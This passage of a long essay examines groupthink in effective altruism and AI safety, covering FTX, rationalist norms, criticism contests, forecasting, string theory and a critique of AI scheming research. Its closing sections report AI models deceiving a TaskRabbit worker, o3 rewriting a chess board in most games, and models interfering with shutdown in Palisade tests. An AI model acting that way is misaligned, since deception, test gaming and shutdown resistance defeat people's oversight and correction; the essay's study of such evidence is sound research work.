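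Of Janis's conditions, high stress fits this case least well. The leaders drew closest to Bankman-Fried in late 2021 and early 2022, when money was plentiful and the movement was growing. TIME suggests that they faced a moral dilemma, because they had doubts about him but his money could do good. That would meet one of Janis's conditions, but MacAskill says he thought the doubts had been answered. If so, he felt no dilemma.

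### Professional investors missed it too

People with no ties to effective altruism also trusted FTX. The venture capital firm Sequoia invested in it, and the company passed an audit. In March 2022 forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year at 1.3 per cent. Before MacAskill joined the Future Fund, he asked a successful crypto investor from outside the movement about Bankman-Fried. The investor replied, "He is a god." Yet John Ray, who took over the bankrupt company, said he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls", according to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018*.

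Studies of groupthink usually lack this kind of comparison, and it counts heavily against a special explanation for the failure to detect the fraud. The formal inquiries support the same view. Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz, which conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew of the fraud. The lead lawyer noted that cooperating witnesses at the trial said only four people had known. Robinson doubts that even his charity's stricter checks would have caught it without an expert audit.

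But investors and charities faced different risks. A venture capital firm can lose its whole investment in one company and make up for it with another. A movement that puts its best-known advocate beside a donor also risks its reputation, and it can't offset that loss with gains elsewhere. The movement also had better information about Bankman-Fried's character. One commenter on *A personal statement on FTX* argued that traders and investors had more technical skill, while MacAskill and the fund's leaders knew more about Bankman-Fried's personality and the people around him.

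The leaders can therefore be excused for missing the theft, since the investors missed it too, but not for vouching for Bankman-Fried. When Elon Musk asked MacAskill in 2022 whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" The 2018 complaints gave him a reason to be more guarded, even if there had been no theft.

### Planning for the loss of a donor

An organisation could have prepared for FTX's failure without suspecting fraud, because cryptocurrency firms fail for many other reasons, such as a hack or a fall in prices. In November 2021, the commenter who worried about FTX put the annual risk of customers losing money at 10 per cent, then lowered it to 5 per cent the following March. At a steady 10 per cent a year, the chance of at least one such loss over three years is 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³).

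Effective Ventures had nonetheless counted on receiving millions from FTX over the coming years. In a 2022 episode that Robinson calls embarrassing, some of the charity's projects spent money that FTX's foundation had promised but not paid, so they were in effect using up the charity's general funds. The charity had no clear process for handling projects that ran out of money.

This criticism is stronger than the charge of failing to spot a criminal, because the remedy was ordinary bookkeeping. The errors also take less psychology to explain, since a young organisation that grows faster than its finance team will make them however close its members are. Still, people who admire a donor may find it harder to plan for his ruin.

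Some grantmakers remained short of money. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) reports that the fund's new, higher standard would have ruled out 28 per cent of its 2022 grants. In July 2023 the fund had just under $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending. It was trying to become more independent of Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45 per cent of its money in 2022, but the loss of the Future Fund made that harder.

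### Criticism and reform

In January 2023 an anonymous group of effective altruists published "Doing EA Better" on the EA Forum. They argued that the movement was too uniform, deferred too much to a few leaders and depended on too few donors. They wanted more people to have a say in how it spent money. Carla Zoe Cremer, who had earlier criticised the movement's preference for like-minded colleagues, wrote in Vox that a community devoted to studying catastrophic risk had neglected the risks in its own institutions. She wanted rules that would constrain leaders whatever their character. Cremer had argued much of this before FTX failed, so her criticism was not just hindsight.

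Their proposals would probably have done little to reveal the hole in FTX's accounts, because a larger vote on grants does not involve auditing the donor. A trusted place to report concerns might have helped more, because it could have brought together the complaints of 2018 and the worries of 2021.

The reforms at Effective Ventures went some way towards this. It appointed chief executives, replaced every member of both boards and strengthened its protection for whistleblowers. It now checks the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000, and gives more weight to judgments about character. It also decided to break itself up so that one project's troubles would no longer endanger the rest. Effective Ventures (2024) announced that the Charity Commission, the British charity regulator, had closed its inquiry that year and found no wrongdoing. The Commission was satisfied that the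 trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's assets and deal with conflicts of interest. That finding concerns their response to the crisis more than their earlier trust in Bankman-Fried.

*We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF and FTX* quotes Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from the Effective Ventures board over what she considered extensive mistakes before and after the collapse. She called for an outside investigation with public findings. Only a summary of Mintz's findings is public, and the investigation and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees.

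Robinson opposes another inquiry, mainly because the people with useful information would have reason not to cooperate. He also doubts that an investigator from outside effective altruism would satisfy the community, which he says has unusually high standards of evidence. The second reason is worrying because a group could use it to dismiss almost any outside critic. He concedes that an inside investigator would not convince sceptics either.

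For a while, people kept quiet more because of lawyers than out of loyalty. In the last weeks of 2022, Effective Ventures required its staff to get central approval for any public statement about FTX. MacAskill had an article ready by March 2023, but Mintz told him that publishing it might compromise the investigation. An outsider could easily have mistaken this silence for agreement.

There was plenty of dissent on the forum. In the comments on MacAskill's reflections, one reader urged the movement to present itself only as a victim and admit no fault, and others replied that the movement had contributed to the disaster. Staw and colleagues predicted such dissent in groups that blame a crisis on their own failings. Recent failure is on Janis's list of conditions for groupthink, yet after the collapse members became more willing to criticise their leaders, at least in public.

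### What the case can show about AI safety researchers

Most AI safety researchers had no part in these decisions. The three leaders who, according to TIME, received warnings were two philosophers and the head of a grantmaker. A student who accepted a summer grant from a regrantor knew little more about Bankman-Fried than a newspaper reader did, and accepting money does not require judging the donor's accounts. Most people now in the field probably joined after FTX failed.

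The FTX collapse is more relevant to the small groups that run funds and charities than to research teams, because it provides little evidence about how a research team judges an experiment. It shows that capable people can share doubts privately for years without anyone collecting them, and that people can dismiss a complaint about a donor because the donor is successful, even when that success doesn't show the complaint is wrong.

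A single case also does not show how often such groups mishandle warnings. Estimating that would require information about the donors they turned away in time, who seldom make the news. Effective Ventures keeps a private list of people whose money it will not accept, and Robinson says that at least one project has decided against approaching a donor because of the new checks.

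## Rationalist norms against conformity and the tests of them

Few communities have written as much about their own risk of conformity as the rationalists. In 2007, two years before he started LessWrong, Yudkowsky warned his readers that a group devoted to clear thinking could turn into something like a cult. Members of the community later adopted several practices meant to make disagreement easier, and paid outsiders and one another to find their mistakes. The effective altruists who criticised their leaders after FTX's collapse were following advice that rationalist writers had given for 15 years.

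### Yudkowsky's warnings

In *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*, Yudkowsky wrote that any group with an unusual goal drifts towards cultish behaviour unless its members constantly work against it, just as a house warms up once the air conditioning is off. Because the drift comes from human nature, an excellent goal doesn't prevent it, and neither does calling the cause "rationality". He thought people should ask how much cultishness a group has and where, and gave the example of journals that favour papers by well-known authors. This is close to Baron's view that the faults of groupthink occur almost everywhere.

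Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, proposed a way for a group to become more extreme without anyone changing their mind. After a scandal or a failed prediction, the most sceptical members tend to leave first, which raises the average strength of belief among those who remain, much as a trapped gas cools when its fastest atoms escape. If ten members hold a belief with strengths from 1 to 10, the average is 5.5. If the two least convinced leave, it rises to 6.5. The remaining members then hear fewer objections, which may strengthen their belief further.

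Yudkowsky concluded that groups should tolerate dissenters for longer than seems justified, because once the outliers have gone, somebody else becomes the oddball. As a counterpoint, he saw some truth in the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's argument that a science makes real progress only after its members adopt a technical language that outsiders can't follow.

One of his examples is now much weaker evidence. The essay cites *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book about a flying saucer group whose members supposedly believed more strongly after the saucers failed to arrive. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly opened archives to argue that the leader recanted and the group soon dissolved. Kelly also cites two studies in which failed prophecies harmed recruitment by the Jehovah's Witnesses, another of Yudkowsky's examples. In a LessWrong discussion, *Debunking When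 Prophecy Fails*, one commenter suspected that Kelly had overstated the discrepancy between the book and the archives, but said they had read neither. Sceptics may still leave a group first, but these cases are poor evidence that those who remain become more fervent.

*Lonely Dissent* is about the difficulty of being the first to object. It draws on the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing actors give the same wrong answer. According to Macmillan's *Effects of Others’ Examples and Opinions*, 75 per cent of more than 100 subjects went along with the actors at least once in 12 trials. A single dissenter greatly reduced conformity. Yudkowsky compared joining a rebellion to wearing black to school, and starting one to wearing a clown suit. He warned people who enjoy dissenting alone that they probably dissent too easily.

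By 2009 Yudkowsky also worried that people like his readers were too ready to object and too embarrassed to agree. *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* describes an appeal for donations to his institute. People who had decided not to give explained why on public mailing lists, while those who gave did so privately, so each donor saw only objections. Frequent arguments on a forum therefore don't rule out groupthink, because they can hide a consensus among people who may not voice their agreement.

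### Practices for disagreeing

Many LessWrong writers begin a post with an "epistemic status", a note on how confident they are and how much work they have done. Others attach probabilities to particular claims. Readers can then distinguish a guess from a result, and a junior researcher can dispute a famous writer's estimate of 60 per cent without suggesting that the writer is foolish. However, a precise number may look better supported than it is.

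Bets and public forecasts make it harder to forget a mistake. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if people were still around in 2030. Caplan had to pay first because Yudkowsky could not collect if humanity had died out. Most useful bets are therefore about earlier events to which the two sides assign different probabilities.

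Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano published such a pair of forecasts in 2022. Christiano gave less than an 8 per cent chance, and Yudkowsky more than 16 per cent, that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal-level results. If the forecasts are treated as exactly 8 and 16 per cent, someone who had trusted both men's views of AI equally should now favour Yudkowsky's by two to one. That is meaningful evidence, but Christiano could easily still be right about how AI will develop.

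The Center for Applied Rationality in Berkeley teaches "double crux", a method for two people who disagree. Each looks for a crux, a belief that would change their conclusion if it turned out to be false, and they try to find one they share. Suppose Ana wants to publish a safety test and Omar wants to keep it secret. Omar thinks companies would train their models to pass a published test. He would support publication if he were wrong about that, and Ana would oppose it if he were right. This is their shared crux, so they can check what happened to earlier published tests instead of arguing about openness in general.

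In 2022 LessWrong gave comments separate scores for quality and agreement. Readers can now reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject, or agree with a comment without implying that it adds much. The agreement score also counts silent supporters who would otherwise be overlooked, as Yudkowsky's donors were.

### Comparison with Janis's remedies

Janis gave his advice mainly to leaders. Besides the measures he drew from the missile crisis, he recommended that members discuss the matter with trusted colleagues outside the group, that someone at each meeting play devil's advocate against the favoured plan, and that the group hold a "second-chance" meeting to air remaining doubts before committing. The table pairs his remedies with their closest rationalist counterparts.

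| Janis's remedy | Closest rationalist practice | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The leader withholds his view at first | None in general use | Prominent writers publish their views, often with probabilities |
| Every member acts as a critic | Double crux, and a general expectation that people will object | Nobody has to take part |
| Independent groups or subgroups | Separate forecasts by individuals | Forecasters have often read the same forum |
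| Outside experts challenge the group | Paid criticism contests | The group writes the question and chooses the winners |
| Someone acts as devil's advocate | Prizes for attacking a plan or belief | The critic may never meet the people who decide |
| A second-chance meeting before a decision | Bets, and LessWrong's yearly review of older posts | The check usually comes after people have acted |

Most rationalist practices help individuals reason or argue, while Janis's remedies mostly change who speaks, when, and to whom. The gap in the first row matters most because the experimental evidence of harm is stronger for directive leaders than for any other condition. Stating probabilities may even widen this gap. When a senior researcher announces a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe, newcomers learn exactly how far their own estimates are from it.

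A research team could combine the two approaches by having each member write down a probability that a project will succeed before they discuss whether to continue it, with the leader revealing hers last. This would keep the rationalists' precision without letting the leader's estimate influence the others.

Some of Janis's ideas have also reached government. According to a New York Times article quoted by a reader of *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, American intelligence agencies had stopped pushing their analysts towards unanimity and used "red teams" to look for weaknesses in a 2007 report on Iran's nuclear programme. The agencies' regular critics praised the result, which shows that they found the procedure credible, but not that it made the report more accurate.

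### Experiments on norms, dissent and voting

The best experimental support for the rationalists comes from two studies in *Quality of decision making and group norms* (Postmes, Spears and Cihangir, 2001). The researchers first gave student groups a task that encouraged either consensus, such as making a poster together, or criticism, such as debating a policy. The groups then made a decision for which no member had all the relevant facts.

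Such a task can mislead a group whose members are all reasoning well. Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates. All three know the same three strengths of the first candidate. The second has six strengths, but each person knows a different two. Everyone arrives preferring the first candidate, by three strengths to two, although the second has twice as many strengths overall. The group will discover this only if members mention the strengths that the others don't know about.

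In both studies, critical norms improved group decisions, while consensus norms did not. The difference appeared to arise because groups with a consensus norm placed more value on information that everyone already had. In the second study, the norms had no effect on people deciding alone, so the benefit came from how the group treated what its members said. A researcher who has learned to spot her own biases may therefore still need colleagues who welcome unfamiliar facts.

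However, the experimenters created each norm shortly before the decision. On a forum, the norm of criticism is years old, and people may have learned which criticisms are safe. The students also had no careers at stake. The studies show that a norm can help a small group share information, but they do not measure whether a community that praises criticism practices it.

In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether a devil's advocate is as useful as someone who really disagrees. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who was known to hold the assigned view anyway. The sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three. In a related experiment the same year, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for what they already believed.

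This counts against one of Janis's remedies, appointing a devil's advocate. People may treat the advocate as part of the procedure, feel that they have considered the other side, and carry on. A safety team would do better to invite someone who already thinks its project is a mistake than to ask a supporter to argue against it. Yudkowsky's advice to tolerate real dissenters fits this evidence well, but the dissenters most worth keeping are also the most likely to leave.

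Votes can weaken independent judgment even when nobody knows who cast them. In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly assigned 101,281 new comments on a news discussion site to receive one extra positive vote, one negative vote or no added vote. The first reader to see a comment with the false positive vote was 32 per cent more likely to vote for it, and its final score was 25 per cent higher on average. Later readers corrected the false negative votes.

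A forum that works in the same way is therefore more likely to overrate a fashionable post than to underrate an unpopular one. LessWrong's separate agreement score doesn't remove this problem, because readers can see earlier votes on both scales. The effect could be stronger on LessWrong than in the experiment, because votes from established members count for more. It could also be weaker, because LessWrong readers know about herding. LessWrong could test this by hiding scores for the first day on a random half of new comments and comparing the results.

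### Contests for criticism

In the summer of 2022, effective altruists ran a contest for criticism of their own movement, partly with money from the FTX Future Fund's regrantors. It attracted 341 entries. At the start of October, six weeks before FTX went bankrupt, the organisers awarded a total of $120,000 to 31 of them.

The two top prizes went to detailed work on calculations. Alex Bates, a health economist, showed how GiveWell, which recommends charities, could handle uncertainty better in its estimates of what a donation achieves. Jennifer Lin reviewed Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when AI might transform the world, which was based partly on comparing computers with brains. Lin's entry is the better example of a community paying for criticism of something it relied on, since Cotra's forecast had influenced many effective altruists' views on AI timelines.

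The Future Fund announced a bolder contest that September. It published its own probabilities about AI, including a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI if advanced AI were built, and offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for arguments that changed them, with larger prizes for larger changes. The fund collapsed before it could judge the entries, so nobody knows whether it would have awarded a large prize for showing that its estimates were badly wrong.

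Open Philanthropy ran a successor contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes for six essays on when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The judges published their own range of estimates beforehand, which put the chance of advanced AI by 2043 at about 10 to 45 per cent, and the chance of it causing an existential catastrophe at about 5 to 50 per cent if it arrived by 2070.

| Prize | Winner | Argument |
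|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish | Interest rates suggest that investors do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution gives no reason to expect AI's abilities to leap suddenly ahead of its alignment |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI is very unlikely to learn by default to deceive its trainers about its goals |
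| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable events in the past can provide a starting estimate of the danger |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | Training AI to imitate people is probably not an existential danger |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Most of the risk lies in a minority of possible futures, so the typical future is safer than the average suggests |

Most of these essays gave reasons to expect advanced AI later, or to fear it less, than many AI safety researchers did. An AI safety funder paid for these arguments, even though they would have made part of its own spending less urgent if they were correct. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the community rewards only people who share its alarm.

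But the prizes don't show that the judges changed their minds. Open Philanthropy said that its judges did not endorse every argument, and that they had sometimes liked an essay because it argued clearly for a conclusion they rejected. Its announcement of the winners gave no revised probabilities. The judges could easily have settled the matter by publishing the same two estimates again after reading the entries, along with any grants they would now make differently.

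### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute did measure whether views moved. In 2023 it brought together 11 experts who were concerned about the danger from AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Over eight weeks they read one another's arguments, discussed them and looked for cruxes. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues published the results in March 2024.

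At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Neither group had moved much towards the other. The participants had spent weeks discussing each other's arguments, so simple ignorance of them does not seem to explain the failure to converge. The researchers found that the groups disagreed mainly about the more distant future, as their expectations for the years up to 2030 differed too little to explain the gap.

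The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their views. One of the best was whether an independent tester would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that, given how likely each group thought each answer was, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap by about 5 per cent, or one percentage point out of 20.

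This result is discouraging for double crux. Ana and Omar's argument depended on a single belief, but a disagreement about AI and human survival may depend on dozens, none of which matters much alone. Looking for a crux would still show people where they differ, even when it cannot lead them to agree.

The groups were closer on the broader question of whether AI would have severe effects on humanity within the next thousand years, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median estimate was 30 per cent, and the concerned group's was 40 per cent. Part of their dispute was therefore about how soon the harm would come and what form it would take.

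The result does not show that either side suffered from groupthink. A group seeking agreement above all else would have moved more. A stubborn group would have stayed where it was, but so would a group with good reasons for its view. All the concerned participants were experts in a field that attracts worried people, while superforecasters are used to questions that resolve within a few years. With only 11 people on each side, different participants could also have changed the medians. The exercise was still a much stronger test of openness than a contest, because the sceptics' estimates counted without the other side's approval.

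### Criticism in the community's own idiom

A group proud of its open-mindedness may listen mainly to critics who sound like its members. The winning essays on AI used probabilities, base rates and economic models, which effective altruists already respect. Bates won prizes in both the 2022 and 2023 contests. Open Philanthropy's question asked for the probability of an existential risk, so an anthropologist who thought "existential risk" was the wrong way to describe the problem would have found it harder to answer at all.

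The rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a version of this complaint while the 2022 contest was still open. He thought its instructions asked critics to start by accepting most of the movement's basic assumptions. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that effective altruists enjoyed criticism of their whole outlook because they could nod, feel humble and change nothing. He thought they found specific criticism of a project much more uncomfortable.

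Both could be right. A group's members can do little with criticism that rejects their premises, but criticism that accepts those premises can't expose errors in the premises themselves. Bates could improve a calculation of how much good a charity does, but his method could not show that such calculations neglect people's rights. This fits the earlier complaint about value alignment, that members welcome only small disagreements.

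The community's defenders can reply that all experts expect critics to have some familiarity with their field. A physicist would not give a prize to an essay that ignored the measurements, and outsiders sometimes object to arguments that nobody has made. Open Philanthropy also could not have compared essays that answered different questions. These are good reasons to require critics to understand the arguments, but not to leave the final judgment entirely to people who accept them.

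A better contest would divide the prize money between two panels. One could consist of AI safety researchers, and the other of qualified people who doubt the field's premises, such as AI ethicists or machine learning professors. The complaint about idiom would look weak if both panels chose the same essays. If they chose entirely different ones, the funder would have found criticism that its own judges were likely to miss. A year later, the funder could list the decisions that either set of essays had changed and publish the list.

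### Formal norms for safety research

Navaie proposes relying less on a forum's culture and more on written obligations. Under the eight principles of his 2026 code for AI safety and alignment, researchers would register their plans in advance, report failures as well as successes, match the strength of a claim to its evidence, have others try to disprove it, and keep their data and code available. They would also make hostile "red team" review routine, keep a register of what they don't know, and label speculation clearly. One reason he gives for requiring hostile review is to prevent groupthink.

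The requirements become stricter as more depends on a claim. A researcher exploring an early idea would have to label conjectures, declare conflicts of interest and list uncertainties. A claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk would need an independent replication or a hostile test, and a company using the claim to justify releasing a model would normally have to follow all eight principles. Researchers could withhold dangerous details, but a committee with at least one independent reviewer would have to record the reason and a date for reconsidering the decision.

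This would fill some of the gaps in the rationalists' practices. An author can ignore a forum comment, but a journal that adopted the code could refuse a paper whose author had ignored a failed replication. Navaie wants a lottery to decide which of the most important claims an independent team must check, so that researchers cannot submit only their safest results. The checkers would also have a real task, which may give them stronger reasons to disagree than a devil's advocate has.

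Navaie tested his scoring system on eight influential papers, giving each principle 0 for absent, 1 for partial and 2 for met. He writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but his table shows averages of 0.75 to 1 in three of the four groups. Only full reporting and the accounting of uncertainty scored zero throughout. A second coder scored three of the papers and gave the same mark in 20 of 24 cases (83 per cent). This agreement suggests that other people can use the system, but the papers were not a random sample.

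No journal or laboratory has tested whether the code improves research, and Navaie says it should be considered a proposal until one has. He suggests comparing projects that follow the code with similar projects that don't. The comparison should count errors found and claims withdrawn, because a team could complete every form and still have its friends do the checking.

A company that adopted the code alone would be at a disadvantage because its competitors would move faster. Navaie therefore suggests that funders set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. For Coefficient Giving, that would be about $18 million to $35 million a year, based on everything it committed to the field in 2025. A funder could reserve half of this money for teams it has never funded, to bring in critics whom the community did not train.

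## Comparisons with string theory and other close-knit sciences

Navaie's suggestion to pay teams to refute prominent claims about AI safety resembles a remedy that physicists argued over twenty years earlier. In *The Trouble with Physics* (2006), Lee Smolin called for more jobs and funding for people who doubted string theory, the leading idea in his field. He also asked whether its supporters showed groupthink. Other close-knit sciences are useful for comparison because most of them have admired leaders and shared assumptions, and in some cases it later became clear who was right.

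### Smolin's charge against string theorists

According to string theory, the smallest particles are vibrating strings. Physicists hope the theory will combine Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics, and many of those working on that problem switched to string theory after 1984. By 2006 it had made no prediction that anyone could test decisively. Smolin worked mainly on a rival approach, loop quantum gravity, but had also published on string theory. He listed seven traits of the string theory community, and the table pairs each with the closest part of Janis's theory.

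| Trait Smolin described | Closest part of Janis's theory |
|---|---|
| Great self-confidence and a sense of belonging to an elite | Overrating the group (symptom) |
| Uniform views on open questions, set by a few leaders | Lack of impartial leadership, homogeneity (conditions) |
| Identification with the group, as with a faith or a party | Cohesion (condition) |
| A sharp boundary between the group and other experts | Insulation (condition) |
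| Little interest in the work of experts outside the group | Insulation (condition) |
| Optimistic readings of the evidence, and belief in results that members have not checked | Closed-mindedness (symptom) |
| Little sense of how much risk a research programme should take | Considering too few alternatives (defect) |

The list mixes conditions, symptoms and a defect, so finding all seven traits in a community would not show that the conditions had caused the rest.

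*Contested Boundaries* (Ritson and Camilleri, 2015) describes Smolin's explanation for string theory's dominance. Universities hired based on citation counts and references from established physicists, both of which favoured the majority, so avoiding string theory was close to "career suicide" for a young theorist. String theorists often wanted to know what senior figures such as Edward Witten thought before giving their own opinion. Peter Woit, another critic, added that people who had spent years mastering such a difficult subject found it hard to leave.

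Much of this evidence was personal experience. First Things' *String orthodoxy* quotes Smolin's report that some young string theorists told him they felt constrained to work on the theory. According to Woit's review, *The Trouble With Physics*, Smolin also thought nearly all string theorists were less dogmatic individually than as a group. If so, they were holding back doubts when together, though fear for their careers would explain this as well as loyalty would.

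*String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) describes a meeting to which string theorists could submit questions. The chair, David Gross, found that the most common questions were about the theory's connection with experiment, and most of the people who submitted questions chose to stay anonymous. Evidently many had doubts they did not want to voice under their own names. But the article rejects Smolin's claim that string theorists neglect the foundations of physics.

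### The replies of Polchinski and Dawid

In *Guest Blogger*, the string theorist Joseph Polchinski accepted that social pressures exist but thought that Smolin and Woit had mistaken a difference of scientific judgment for a sociological effect. He argued that string theorists included mavericks who had made their names in other parts of physics and would have returned to them if they had stopped believing in the theory. He also denied that young theorists were afraid of their elders, citing a meeting where Witten was pessimistic about a problem and his former student Eva Silverstein presented a solution to it.

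Smolin's book claimed that Polchinski and a colleague had ignored an important mathematical question, and gave this as an example of groupthink. Polchinski (2007), in *Guest Post*, replied that he and Smolin had discussed the question in detail while Smolin was writing the book, and that he had specific reasons for thinking it was not a problem. A critic who sees only that a group has stopped discussing a question cannot tell whether its members have avoided it or answered it. Polchinski conceded that younger people trained only in string theory might find it harder to move to other fields.

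In *Response to review of The Trouble with Physics by Joe Polchinski*, Smolin (2007) wrote that his book had not gone as far as saying that groupthink fully described string theorists. He changed his mind when a few of them called the critics cranks and proudly refused to read their books. But he said that the vast majority of string theorists he had met since were friendly. Polchinski thought the angry ones were reacting to a distorted account of their work. Anger at a public attack is poor evidence of how a group discusses its own problems in private.

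In *String and M-theory* (2011), the physicist Michael Duff pointed out that most bright young physicists were "voting with their feet" for string theory. Smolin could reply that they were going where the jobs were. Both explanations predict the same choice, so recruitment is not evidence for one over the other. The steep rise in applications to MATS is ambiguous for the same reason.

The philosopher Richard Dawid, who trained as a physicist, made a more general defence in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013). He argued that scientists can have good reasons to trust a theory before they can test it: they have looked hard for alternatives and found none, the theory explains things it was not designed to explain, and earlier theories with these advantages, such as the Standard Model of particle physics, later passed their tests. In 2015 Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger proved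 that, under certain assumptions, failing to find an alternative makes a theory more probable.

Failing to find a rival to a theory is stronger evidence for the theory when people have looked harder. Suppose there is an even chance that a theory has a serious rival nobody has thought of yet. If a broad search would find an existing rival 80 per cent of the time, then finding nothing raises the chance that there is none from 50 to 83 per cent. If nearly everyone works on the favoured theory, so that the search would find a rival only 20 per cent of the time, the chance rises only to 56 per cent. Dawid's argument is therefore weakest in a community with groupthink, whose members search poorly for alternatives, and can't be used to show that a community is free of groupthink.

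### How AI safety compares with string theory

AI safety researchers can test many of their claims much more easily than string theorists can. Polchinski explains that to see a string directly, physicists would probably have to probe a length a trillion trillion times smaller than an atom. A safety researcher can test a claim about a current AI model in an afternoon, and a sceptic with access to the same model can repeat the test. Claims about AI more capable than people are harder to check, because no such system exists. But AI models keep getting closer to the systems that worry the community, whereas the length physicists would have to probe to see strings stays the same.

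The two fields are more evenly matched on control of jobs. Coefficient Giving supplied 72 per cent of philanthropic funding in 2025, the kind of concentration Smolin complained about. However, safety researchers who lose faith in the field can use most of the same skills in ordinary machine learning, often for more money. They also need less training to start, since MATS invites applications from people with no machine learning experience. Woit's explanation that string theorists stay because they have invested too much to leave is therefore less convincing for AI safety.

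String theory's critics had a weaker platform than AI safety's critics have. Ritson and Camilleri report that some physicists dismissed Woit's criticism as journalism because he published it mainly on a blog. The AI safety community itself often publishes on forums, while many of its critics publish in journals and at conferences. Outside criticism can also have consequences whether or not it is correct. Duff noted that two European research networks on string theory lost their funding shortly after Smolin's and Woit's books appeared.

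The two fields also differ in their rival programmes. String theory's defenders told critics to produce a better theory instead of complaining, which is fair only if the rivals have had similar resources. Carlo Rovelli, a leading loop quantum gravity theorist, admitted that his own approach had no experimental support either. AI safety has several competing lines of research, and some members want to make AI models safer while others want to stop building them. Still, Transformer complains that research is concentrated in a few small clusters instead of spread across many approaches.

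Members who disagree about methods may still share a premise. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the usual picture of superintelligence. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and want governments to focus on making society resilient. Their view is a closer counterpart to loop quantum gravity than any programme inside the community is. A funder worried about Smolin's charge could check whether it has ever paid for research that starts from this view.

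String theorists also changed direction without conceding defeat. By 2015, Ritson and Camilleri saw signs that the controversy had faded and that many string theorists had left unification, at least temporarily, for cosmology and quantum field theory. A community that looks monolithic to its critics can therefore still change direction within ten years.

### Ape language and AI scheming

In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe like a child and taught her American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Koko, a gorilla trained by Francine Patterson, learned more than 1,000. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how this promising research collapsed. The psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting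 him. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that mostly repeated a request for an orange. After Terrace published his results in 1979, funders withdrew.

Summerfield and his colleagues, all at the UK AI Security Institute, see the same faults in research on AI scheming. They say researchers rely on anecdotes, often omit control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe results in language that suits human minds better than AI models. They do think AI systems might scheme, and they want better evidence because the danger could be serious.

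In a widely repeated anecdote, GPT-4 tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out computer programs. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested the website and operated the browser for the model. In a study of chess, the definition of hacking included unexpected moves because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though it could also just have been playing badly. But Summerfield and colleagues accepted the same study's finding that OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games.

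They also object to test scenarios with menacing storylines. A model told both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down may sometimes keep working, and researchers may report that it resists shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, might give similarly inconsistent answers without alarming anyone.

According to Summerfield and colleagues, most of the studies they criticise come from a small set of overlapping authors in a close-knit community that expects very powerful AI soon. They thought this created a constant risk of bias and "groupthink". They did not count the authors, but their reference list offers some support, since Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research co-wrote at least three of the studies. The overlap means the studies are not fully independent, but it does not show that anyone suppressed a doubt. A few people write most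 of the papers in many young specialisms.

They also answer objections they expect from safety researchers. One is that anecdotes are enough when the aim is to find the worst case. They reply that a tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and only a repeated pattern can distinguish the two. Another is that AI models, unlike chimpanzees, improve quickly. They grant this and accept that releasing rough results early is sometimes justified, but they think the field puts too much emphasis on speed.

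Another objection is that the stakes are high enough for researchers to accept any sign of scheming as evidence. Summerfield and colleagues reply that letting the stakes affect how one reads the evidence leads to groupthink. They are right about beliefs, but their reply is compatible with acting cautiously. A company can decide that a 5 per cent chance of scheming is too high to release a model without pretending that the chance is 50 per cent.

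### Later evidence on scheming

Some of the evidence since then supports the critics. In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind re-examined the best-known shutdown experiment, run by the non-profit Palisade Research. When they told the models clearly that shutting down took priority over the task, the models stopped resisting. They published this on the Alignment Forum, so the correction came from safety researchers through one of the community's own channels. Palisade then reported more tests in which several models still sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism despite explicit instructions not to.

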